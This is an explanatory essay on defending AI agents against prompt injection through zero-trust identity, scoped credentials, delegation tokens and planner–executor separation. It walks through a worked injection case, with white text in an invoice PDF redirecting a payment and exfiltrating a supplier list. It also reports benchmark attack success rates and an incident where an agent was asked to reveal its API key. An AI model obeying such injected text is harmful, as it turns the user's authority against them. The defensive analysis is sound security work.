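# Zero-trust identity for AI agents and the separation of planning from execution

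## How an agent with valid credentials can be turned against its user

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment system. Somebody has to give the agent authority to use these tools. The agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, in emails, web pages and attached files. This combination creates a security problem because a stranger who cannot log in to anything may still be able to write a sentence that the agent acts on with its user's authority.

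Two families of defence address this problem. Zero trust, which comes from network security, gives the agent its own cryptographic identity (a workload identity) with narrow, short-lived permissions, and checks every request it makes. The other approach splits the agent into a planner, which turns the user's request into steps before any untrusted text arrives, and an executor, which carries out the steps and handles the results. A small example shows why someone would want both.

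### One invoice in the loop

A hypothetical bookkeeper, Dana, asks her agent to pay this week's invoices. The agent can read her email, open the attached PDFs, match them to purchase orders, schedule bank payments and send messages.

Most agents run in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides into six steps. The agent takes in the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch background documents, and it may reason about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Software outside the model executes the call. The result is added to the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output, and the loop starts again.

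Dana's request enters the context, the model writes a call that searches the mailbox, and the mail software returns the week's messages. The model then calls a PDF reader on each attachment. One PDF is an invoice for 4,200 euros from a supplier whose account on file is account A. Someone has added white text to the white page below the total, with instructions to pay account B instead and to forward the company's supplier list to an outside address. The PDF reader extracts text of any colour, so the hidden instructions enter the context along with the invoice number and the amount.

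An unprotected agent can now make two harmful calls. The model looks up the purchase order, finds that 4,200 euros matches, and writes a payment call with the right supplier and amount but account B. The bank's software confirms that the agent's credential permits it to schedule payments, and schedules this one. On a later turn, the model writes a call to email out the supplier list, which Dana never asked for. The mail server also checks the credential and sends the message. The agent then reports that it has paid the week's invoices.

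The stray email is a change of control flow, meaning which actions happen and in what order. Dana did want to make a payment, so sending it to Account B is a change of data flow, where the action is right but a value in it is wrong. The difference matters because a defence that stops the email can still let the payment through.

Both halves depend on prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in a stranger's text as if Dana had written them. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to a lack of privilege separation. The developer's instructions, Dana's request and the contents of the PDF share one context, and the model processes them as a single sequence even though developers put separators between them.

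*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field such as a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and has no separate channel for instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over data, mark which passages are data, or scan for attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. His argument is based on how models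 work and does not establish how often attacks succeed against a given model. Measured success rates for the simpler attacks have fallen a long way since 2024.

### Why the credential did not help

Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

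Authentication worked in that story. The operating system correctly identified the program, and the program had the permission it used. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, and had no way to specify which one to use for each file. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them.

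Dana's agent fits the description closely. Whoever wrote the hidden text cannot schedule payments from her company's account, but the agent can. Stronger authentication would not lead the bank to reject the request, because the request did come from Dana's agent.

Tymshare first fixed the problem with a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and by then the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both name a thing and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, a user who wants output in a file must give the program the right to write to that file, and knowing the billing file's name doesn't give anyone access to it.

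David C thinks the cure carries over to agents only in part. He argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the damage with safeguards that contain no language model. His working assumption is that an injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He is probably right about the model, but Hardy's idea still applies outside it. If the agent holds a payment right only for account A, the model's confusion about account B does no harm.

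David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The rule is attractive but unworkable for Dana as it stands. Once her agent had opened a supplier's PDF, it would have only the supplier's privileges, so it could not pay the supplier. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states a less restrictive version, in which an agent may take in untrusted input, but it must then be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. The paper gives the example of an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In a naive build, one malicious file can inject instructions to read arbitrary files and email them to the attacker. Separating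 the planner from the executor is one way to let payments go ahead without letting the file influence the choice of actions.

### What zero trust adds

Identity is still worth having, provided we distinguish three terms. Identification gives the agent its own name, so that other systems can distinguish it from Dana. Authentication checks proof that the name belongs to the software using it. Authorization decides whether that software may take the specific action it requests.

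In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) cover prompt injection and authorization under separate headings. They ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the harm after it occurs. Under authorization, they ask how anyone can set "least privilege" for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed. The paper, which was open for comment until April 2026, does not answer this question.

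The principles they want to apply come from an earlier NIST document, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which sets out an alternative to the traditional office network. Traditional networks had a firewall at the perimeter and gave anyone who had logged in broad access to what was inside, so attackers who got past the firewall could move around freely. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside. A request from the company's own network therefore has to meet the same requirements as one from outside. Each decision grants the least privilege that the task needs, and access to one resource doesn't automatically give access to another.

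A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, using the organisation's rules and information about the requester, including its identity, the state of its software and its past behaviour. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the request and passes or blocks it. Rose and colleagues compare the pair to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone beyond the checkpoint is in an "implicit trust zone", where the checkpoint cannot control what happens. The zone should therefore be as small as possible, and the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects.

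The document defines zero trust in terms of "per-request" access decisions, but its third principle grants access "per-session" and allows the evaluation to have happened only "sometime recently". The difference matters little when a person is reading a file. But Dana's agent may be sound when its session opens and under an attacker's control a few seconds later, after reading one PDF, so only per-request decisions are much use here.

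How much of the attack zero trust stops depends on how narrow the agent's permissions are. An agent that pays invoices has no obvious need to email people outside the company, and without that permission it can't email them the supplier list, whatever the model writes. The payment is harder to stop. If the rule at the policy decision point is "this agent may schedule payments", the transfer to account B passes, because the agent is correctly identified, authenticated and, under that rule, authorized. If the rule is "this agent may pay suppliers at the account on file", the transfer fails. Zero trust provides a place to put the second rule and a reason to check it every time, but someone still has to think of the rule, write it, and protect the file of accounts from the attacker.

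### The attacker from here on

From here on, we assume the attacker controls content that the executor reads and may control the executor entirely, including every tool call it proposes. We make this pessimistic assumption because nobody can list in advance everything a well-chosen piece of text will make a model do. We also assume the attacker cannot alter the planner's input, which consists of Dana's request and the developer's instructions. The attacker also cannot alter the interpreter, the non-AI code that runs the plan and enforces its rules.

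In an unprotected agent, a single model both plans and executes, so this attacker can control both. The assumption also excludes some real attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that users sometimes paste malicious text into their own requests without noticing, which would corrupt the planner's input. Wang and colleagues treat training data and retrieved reference documents as only partially trusted because some attackers can poison them before the agent runs.

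### How researchers keep score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark used to test many of these defences. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking) with working tools and a stored state that the tools change. Each setting has user tasks and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. Banking has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 pairs. The four settings together have 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which make 629 pairs. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, which is almost the same as Dana's request.

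The benchmark yields three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task, with no harmful side effects, while an injection is present. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. All three are necessary because an agent that stops whenever it sees odd text in a PDF would have an attack success rate of zero but leave Dana's suppliers unpaid. Ordinary code computes the scores by checking the final state, including whether money moved and to whom, because a language model acting as judge might be fooled by the same injection as the agent.

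In 2024, a generic message claiming that an important task had to come first succeeded against GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, in 47.7% of pairs when it named the user and the model correctly. With either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. A simple defence brought the success rate down to 7.5%. The model chose the tools it would need before reading anything untrusted, and the software disabled the rest. But in 17% of the pairs, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's, as they are when Dana asks for payments and the attacker wants one.

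Researchers still use AgentDojo alongside newer benchmarks. In October 2026 *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) used it with attacks that adapt to the defence, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the paper for an on-device agent model, used an enlarged version with 949 scenarios, in which an attacking model refines its injection up to six times. *StepGuard* (2026) reported results on both AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn.

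The fixed attack goals, however, now do little to distinguish models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven recent models on AgentDojo and found first-attempt success rates between 0% and 2.2% for these goals. It also tested near-target attacks, which aim for an outcome close to what the user asked for. When that outcome was incorrect but not harmful, the first-attempt success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 13.7%, up from 0.8% for fixed goals, and it reached 32.4% within three attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, the most resistant of the seven, the first-attempt rate rose from 0.7% to 3.4%, and reached 7.5% within three. Rates were lower when the nearby outcome was harmful, at 2.1% on the first attempt and 5.7% within three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Account B is a wrong argument in an otherwise correct tool call, so it more closely resembles a near-target attack, and a low success rate for fixed goals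 is weak evidence that a model would resist it.

Wang and colleagues had made a similar criticism in February. They argue that in AgentDojo and four other benchmarks, the user's prompt settles nearly everything the agent should do, so a defence can score well by ignoring what the agent reads. Their own benchmark, AgentPI, includes tasks in which the agent must take a value, such as an account number, from a document. The defences they tested, including two that check the agent's tool calls, made little difference when the injection corrupted that value. The checks passed these calls, they explain, because the tool itself was allowed. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so the exact rates probably do not transfer, but this explanation does not depend on the model.

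*AgentDyn* (2026) also moves towards tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn, and every defence built around GPT-4o lost much of its utility. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by how much the user leaves unspecified, and counts only 18 as fully specified. It also relays AgentDyn's result for CaMeL, a design that fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL scored zero on all three measures with every model tried, meaning that no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn runs because the design would have needed extensive policies written for each suite.

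## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

A rule such as "this agent may pay suppliers at the account on file" only works if the payment software can identify the agent making the request. Often it can't, because people give agents their own passwords, API keys and session cookies. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, calls this habit the most pressing security threat to agent systems. If Dana's agent logs in as Dana, the bank's records show that Dana paid account B, whether she or the agent did it. Nobody can cut off the agent without locking her out too.

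NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, lists five bad practices that agent builders are repeating: sharing credentials, using long-lived static credentials, granting overly broad access, running an agent on someone's computer under that person's account, and relying too heavily on human approval. They compare agents that keep asking for permission to attackers who flood a person with login prompts until the person taps "approve". They recommend giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. They concede that this is harder outside companies, since a business that serves the public has little control over its customers' agents and may struggle to distinguish them from the customers. In October, Booth (2026) followed the post with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity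 Management Systems*.

### Registering the agent

Registering an agent mostly means recording that it exists, what it is for, which software it runs, which tools it may access and who is responsible for it. For Dana's agent, the owner is the person the finance department calls when account B appears in the ledger. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), by the digital identity software company SpruceID, proposes that an agent's metadata name both an owner and a responsible legal person. Naming both is useful because the company remains liable after an employee leaves.

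Registering an agent often amounts to giving it a password. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents that use a fixed client name and a fixed secret to register with an identity provider, a server that issues access tokens. Any program that presents the secret gets a token as that agent, so even an accurate register entry isn't tied to the software that is running.

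### Attesting the software

Before issuing an identity to a piece of software, an issuer can check evidence of what is running and where, which is called attestation. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for these software identities, known as workload identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. NIST names SPIFFE among the existing mechanisms that companies can use for AI agents, although neither SPIFFE nor SPIRE was designed for them.

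A program that fetches its passwords from a vault needs a password for the vault, and someone has to store that password somewhere. SPIRE avoids this problem by relying on facts that the machine and its operating system can observe about a program, so the program doesn't need a secret to start with. Suppose Dana's company runs her agent in a container (a package of a program and the files it needs) on a rented cloud server. The process then goes as follows.

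1. **Registration.** An administrator creates an entry on the SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name, such as "finance/invoice-agent" within the company's trust domain, with the conditions a process must meet to receive that name. The conditions might be a particular group of servers, a particular service account and the hash (a digital fingerprint) of a particular container image.
2. **Node attestation.** A helper program runs on every server. SPIRE calls this program an "agent", although it contains no language model. When the helper starts, it sends the SPIRE server evidence of which machine it is on, for example a document signed by the cloud provider or proof from a security chip. The SPIRE server verifies the evidence and gives the helper an identity of its own.
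3. **Workload attestation.** The invoice agent's process connects to the helper over a local socket, a channel open only to programs on the same machine. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, and looks up that process's user account, container image and other properties. It compares these with the registration entries.
4. **Issue.** If an entry matches, the helper generates a pair of keys and asks the SPIRE server to sign a certificate that contains the agent's name and public key. SPIFFE's term for this identity document is an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). The process receives the certificate, the private key and the information it needs to check other programs' certificates.
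5. **Rotation and revocation.** The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it well before it expires. To revoke the identity, the administrator deletes the entry. The agent then gets no further certificates, and its last one soon runs out.

The company's payment service can now check that a request comes from the registered invoice agent. An outside bank will usually require its own kind of token, which the agent can get by presenting its certificate to a token server that accepts it.

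The result is only as precise as the conditions in the entry. If the entry specifies only a container image, every process in the container qualifies, including a command shell that a compromised agent has started. The administrator can add the hash of the executable file, but for an agent written in Python, that file is the interpreter, which has the same hash whichever script it runs.

### What counts as the same agent

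The hash of a container image covers the agent's code. It also covers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the list of tools, if the developers package them in the image and don't load them later. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can hash the weights too. But many agents call a model on a vendor's servers, and then attestation can show at most which model name the code specifies. The company has to trust the vendor about which model runs under that name. A new model can behave differently with the same prompt and tools, so it seems sensible to treat a model upgrade as a new version of the agent and review the agent again, even if the model's name stays the same.

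None of these checks covers what the model has read since it started. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as its running software and model together with its "unique state, memory, and interaction history at a given point in time". By that definition, Dana's agent becomes a different instance when it opens the PDF. SPIRE would still give it the same certificate, because the image, the machine and the account have not changed. Attestation can therefore stop someone who runs an altered copy of the agent, or a different program under its name, but it can't detect that the genuine agent is now following a stranger's instructions. Hashing the context as well wouldn't solve this, because a hash can show which text the model received but not whether the text was safe.

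Builders also have to choose how long an identity lasts. Booth and colleagues ask in their concept paper whether it should be fixed or depend on the task. A lasting identity gives the payment service a stable name to use in its rules and gives auditors a history. With a separate identity for each task, an investigator can find everything one run did, and an administrator can stop that run without stopping the others. Huang and colleagues use both kinds of identity. A long-lived agent keeps its identity across restarts, while each execution of a short-lived agent gets a new one, even if it runs for only seconds. Copied agents and sub-agents also get new identities, each linked to the parent agent.

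They also describe the overhead of giving each agent its own credentials. A retailer might run thousands of shopping assistants that exist for a few minutes each, and its systems would have to issue, check and revoke tokens for all of them.

Most builders can combine the two approaches. SpruceID recommends a lasting identity with short-lived capabilities. Dana's agent could keep the name "invoice-agent" for use in rules and receive a new number for each run, which would appear in its tokens and logs. Some designs go further and limit a credential to one step of a plan.

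### Keys, tokens and proof of possession

Once the agent has an identity, it needs credentials that its tools will accept. The simplest credential is a static API key, a long random string that the service looks up in a list. Anyone with the string can use it until someone deletes it from the list. NIST objects that such a key doesn't prove who is calling and usually gives access to everything the service offers.

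A bearer token also works for anyone who holds it, but it can be much more limited. An authorization server issues the token with an expiry time, an audience (the service it is meant for) and a scope (what the holder may do there). Companies often use bearer tokens with OAuth 2.0, the standard way to let one program use another service without a user's password.

A sender-constrained token works only if the sender proves that it holds a matching private key. It can do this with mutual TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, such as the one SPIRE issued, and proves during the opening handshake that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server writes a hash of that certificate into the token. The payment service then hashes the certificate presented on the connection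 and rejects the token if the two hashes differ.

With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent's software proves in each request that it holds the private key tied to its token. The software generates a pair of keys, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. Someone who copies only the token can't produce a valid statement. Even a copy of the whole request can't be redirected to another address, or repeated if the service remembers which numbers it has seen. DPoP also works when a proxy ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the service, which can prevent the service from seeing the client's certificate.

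The signed statement in DPoP does not cover the request body, which would normally contain a payment's account number. Signing the body too would not help Dana, because her own agent wrote account B into it.

The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, is extending workload identity in this direction. SPIFFE's identity document can be a certificate or a token, but the token is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. WIMSE's drafts define an identity token that contains the workload's public key, and a separate proof that the workload signs for each request. An agent could then prove its identity through a chain of proxies, and to services that use different identity software, without exposing a token that others could reuse. NIST classes WIMSE as an emerging standard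 that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth.

### How much a short lifetime helps

A 90-day key lasts 12,960 times as long as a 10-minute token. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment in its life can expect to use the key for 45 days or the token for 5 minutes. The shorter lifetime therefore helps greatly against a thief who copies the credential once and keeps no access to the system.

An attacker can do expensive damage in five minutes. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars, an average of at least $10,000 every five minutes. Data theft can be even faster. In *AWS Security Digest #260*, a personal news digest, zabuqasem describes experiments in which AI agents started with a leaked Amazon cloud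 key and were copying out stored data about a minute later.

A short token lifetime protects much less against an attacker who controls a live agent, because the agent keeps renewing its credentials. If someone takes time D to notice and stop the renewals, and each token lasts for time L, the attacker has access for up to D + L. When D is three weeks, cutting L from an hour to ten minutes removes 50 minutes from a total of more than 30,000.

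METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its researchers had been running agents on a personal cloud server in March. A flaw in the server's dashboard silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent to reveal its API key, and added their own login key to get back in. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

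If the credential had been a 10-minute token, a stolen copy would soon have stopped working, but the attacker could presumably have used their access to the server to keep fetching new ones. METR attributes the delay to problems with detection. Its staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages, its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that hit usage limits, and it could not put a spending cap on that key. Afterwards METR shortened the life of its credentials, added spending alerts where it could, and began monitoring for unusual key usage.

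### Revocation and the federal guidance

Revocation is meant to reduce D, but how fast it works depends on how services check tokens. A service that checks each token with the authorization server detects a revocation immediately. Many services verify the token's signature themselves, which is quicker, but they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) notes that system-wide revocation is not always possible for locally checked tokens. In those cases, the expiry time is the only reliable limit on how long a revoked token can be used.

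The guidance that Jadhav describes is NIST Interagency Report 8587, on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse. NIST (2026) worked on it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and announced the final version on 15 September. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its main requirements. Access tokens should last no more than an hour. Each must have an explicit audience, and services must reject any that lack one. Nobody may write tokens to logs. Agent builders could easily break this rule by accident, since many of them save the model's entire context for debugging.

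The report also recommends that operators replace the keys authorization servers use to sign tokens at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and at least once a year elsewhere. A stolen signing key is far worse than a stolen token because the thief can use it to forge new tokens. In one of the two incidents behind the guidance, foreign attackers forged tokens with a signing key that had been exposed by mistake and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. MeriTalk reports that the final text is less prescriptive than the December 2025 draft about how to protect keys and focuses on outcomes.

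The guidance is voluntary. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, it mainly covers tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one. An ordinary static API key, like the one METR lost, falls outside that main scope. The guidance applies to signed tokens that AI agents use, but NIST acknowledges that agents raise wider identity and access problems that the guidance does not address.

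### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

METR's attacker got the key by asking for it. Anything in the model's context, or in a file or setting its tools can read, can end up in its output. A credential broker avoids this by holding the secrets in a separate program. The model writes a payment call with no credential in it, and the broker adds the token before sending the call to the bank.

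zabuqasem describes two brokers for agents that use Amazon's cloud. In one design the agent receives fake access keys. It signs its requests with them, and a proxy checks each request, signs it again with the real credentials and logs which permissions it used. An attacker who talks the agent into revealing its key learns a string that is useless anywhere except through the proxy. The other design keeps short-lived credentials in a broker's memory, and the agent reaches them through a local socket, so they never sit in a configuration file. This broker still has to know which program is asking, and SPIRE's workload attestation could tell it. The private keys for DPoP or mutual TLS need the same protection, because an agent that can read both the token and the key can leak both.

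A broker keeps the attacker from stealing the credential, but the attacker can still use it through the agent unless the broker also checks each payment against a rule.

Brokers also gather secrets in one place. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) covers an October attack on OpenCode Console, a service that manages its users' keys for several AI providers. Users reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, and OpenCode has not disclosed how the attackers got in. A broker that holds ten-minute tokens for one company is a much less attractive target than a service with permanent keys for many customers.

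### The Salesloft Drift theft

The largest theft of an AI agent's credentials described here involved Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams owned by Salesloft. The theft did not involve tricking a model. Customers connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports, based on the company's findings, that the attacker downloaded the contents of several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker later got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that when Salesloft published these findings, it had not explained how the attacker got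 into the GitHub account.

The attacker used the tokens against Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker exported large volumes of data and searched it for more credentials, including Amazon keys and passwords. The attacker also used tokens for a separate email connection to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

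Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report from The Hacker News (2025). One victim, the internet company Cloudflare, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them.

Sender-constrained tokens would probably have helped most. Larsen and colleagues list internet addresses that the attacker used, and many belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The attacker was evidently using the tokens from outside Drift's systems, where copies of sender-constrained tokens would have failed. This assumes that Drift would have stored the private keys where the attacker couldn't copy them, rather than beside the tokens. Even if the keys had been locked in hardware, an attacker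 who remained inside Drift's environment might have been able to get requests signed there.

Short-lived access tokens alone would have done little to stop the attacker, who also took refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Even a 10-minute token would have lasted long enough to extract the text of Cloudflare's support cases, which took the attacker just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. Revoking the tokens worked, but it happened 12 days after their first known use.

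Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage at each customer, since a sales chat agent has no obvious need to export every support case in bulk. It was also a weakness that one company held working tokens for so many others. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) analyses the incident as an attack path from a single compromise to hundreds of Salesforce customers. Attesting Drift's software would have made no difference by itself, because the tokens worked without it.

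### Whether agents need a new identity system

All the controls so far adapt systems that companies built for people and ordinary software. Huang and colleagues argue that this is not enough, and propose a new system based on decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials. A decentralized identifier is a name that its holder can create without a central registry. It points to a document containing the holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder, for instance that Dana's company operates this agent and allows it to handle invoices. Anyone the agent shows the statement to can check the signature against the issuer's public key.

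The paper's best argument concerns agents from different organisations. Suppose an agent from one company asks an agent from another to process data. OAuth and similar protocols assume that both sides trust a common identity provider, so without one the companies need shared secrets or a special arrangement for each pair of agents. With verifiable credentials, the second agent could check the first agent's owner and permissions directly. The paper also proposes a naming service that lets agents find each other, and a layer that would revoke a compromised agent's sessions everywhere at once. Its proposed zero-knowledge proofs would let an agent prove that it meets a requirement without revealing the underlying data.

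Some of their other examples involve problems that a new identity format would not solve. In one, an inventory agent with permission to update stock levels tries to set all of them to zero. The warehouse software can identify the agent but has no rule against the request. A company using decentralized identifiers must also still decide which issuers to trust, since anyone can create an identifier and sign statements with it. SPIFFE already lets two organisations accept each other's identities if they exchange verification keys beforehand. The new design would make it easier to deal with strangers, provided that someone both sides trust has vouched for them.

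NIST argues the opposite, that the bad practices in its August post are decades old and existing standards address them. Companies can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens for a specific audience, and many vendors are building agent registries on the same foundations. NIST accepts that the standards will have to evolve, but it would extend them rather than replace them, and it warns that gaps in a company's current identity systems will get worse as agents multiply. A commenter writing for the identity company Hushmesh objects that an agent built this way inherits every weakness of the organisation that runs it, including those in its administration and key management, which other organisations have no way to verify. The objection is fair, although Hushmesh sells an alternative.

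The evidence favours the existing standards, mainly because companies have used them at scale for ordinary software. Huang and colleagues list five contributions: a critique of current protocols, a definition of agent identity, an architecture, an account of its life cycle and a comparison of ways to deploy it. None is a working implementation or a measurement of security, speed or cost. NIST's post offers no measurements on agents either.

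Huang and colleagues accept that OAuth can serve a single agent that acts for one user with that user's consent, which is Dana's situation. Verifiable credentials might still become useful to her if suppliers signed statements of their own bank details. A PDF listing account B would then fail the check, unless the attacker had also stolen the supplier's signing key. Her company can get much the same protection today by comparing each payment with the account on file.

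## Passing on a user's authority and checking each request

An identity names the invoice agent but doesn't authorize it to spend money. Dana has that authority and can pass it on in two ways. With impersonation, the agent gets a credential that identifies its holder as Dana, so the payment log shows that Dana paid account B. With delegation, the agent acts under its own name, with a credential that also records that it acts for Dana, so the log shows that the invoice agent paid account B on Dana's behalf.

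Sharing a password is the crudest form of impersonation, but a company can also set up impersonation on purpose. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for trading one token for another, allows impersonation limited in scope, in time or to a single use. Those limits reduce the damage, but the service at the other end still can't tell the agent from the person. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) includes members' accounts of private equity firms whose AI assistants use a partner's login to search files and email before a merger, and of insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

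### Trading Dana's token for the agent's

Token exchange supports both methods. For delegation, the invoice run would go as follows.

1. Dana signs in, and the company's authorization server issues a token that identifies her, called the subject token.
2. The agent sends the server this token together with one that identifies the agent, called the actor token. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it wants there.
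3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token may contain a `may_act` field that names who may do so.
4. The server issues a new token for the payment service. It typically issues no refresh token, so the agent has to return with a valid subject token when the new one expires.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
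  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1791367800
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the server that signed the token.
- `sub` is the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using.
- `act` is the actor, the agent using it.
- `aud` is the audience, the service that should accept the token.
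- `scope` is what the agent may do at that service.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:10 UTC on 7 October 2026.

If a developer leaves the actor token out of the request and sends only Dana's token, delegation is impossible and the agent can only impersonate her. Even when the agent sends both tokens, Jones and colleagues let the server decide whether the new token names both parties. They also warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the software making the request, a thief can exchange one stolen token for others.

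A token with two scopes and two audiences (the services it is valid for) grants both scopes at both services, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent needs to read the mailbox and create payments, and its developer requests a single token with the scopes "read" and "create" for the mail server and the payment service. The agent can now also create emails, which is the permission the attacker needs to send out the supplier list. A separate token for each service would avoid this.

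McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that OAuth's various token formats have no consistent way to record the actor, so companies use their own conventions. The proposal separates three identities that developers can easily confuse. `client_id` identifies the software registration, `sub` the person who authorized the work, and `act.sub` the agent doing it. These identities differ when, for example, one registered platform runs dozens of agents for hundreds of employees. McGuinness also proposes a field for the type of actor, which a service could use to apply stricter rules to AI agents than to human assistants.

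### Two sub-agents

Many agents hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent passes its matched invoices to a payments sub-agent, which starts a scheduling sub-agent for each invoice. Each agent should receive less of Dana's authority than the agent that called it.

| Hop | Holder | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dana | Read and send company email, edit supplier records, pay anyone up to 50,000 euros |
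| 1 | Invoice agent | Read the invoice mailbox, pay suppliers at their accounts on file up to 5,000 euros per payment |
| 2 | Payments sub-agent | Make the same payments, with no access to email |
| 3 | Scheduling sub-agent | Pay 4,200 euros to account A for one invoice |

This rule is called attenuation. Let *P*ₖ be the set of requests that the holder at hop *k* may make, counting a payment to account A and a payment to account B as different requests. Attenuation then requires

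*P*ₖ ⊆ *P*ₖ₋₁ for every *k* ≥ 1.

It follows that *P*ₖ ⊆ *P*₀, so no agent in the chain can do anything that Dana herself could not.

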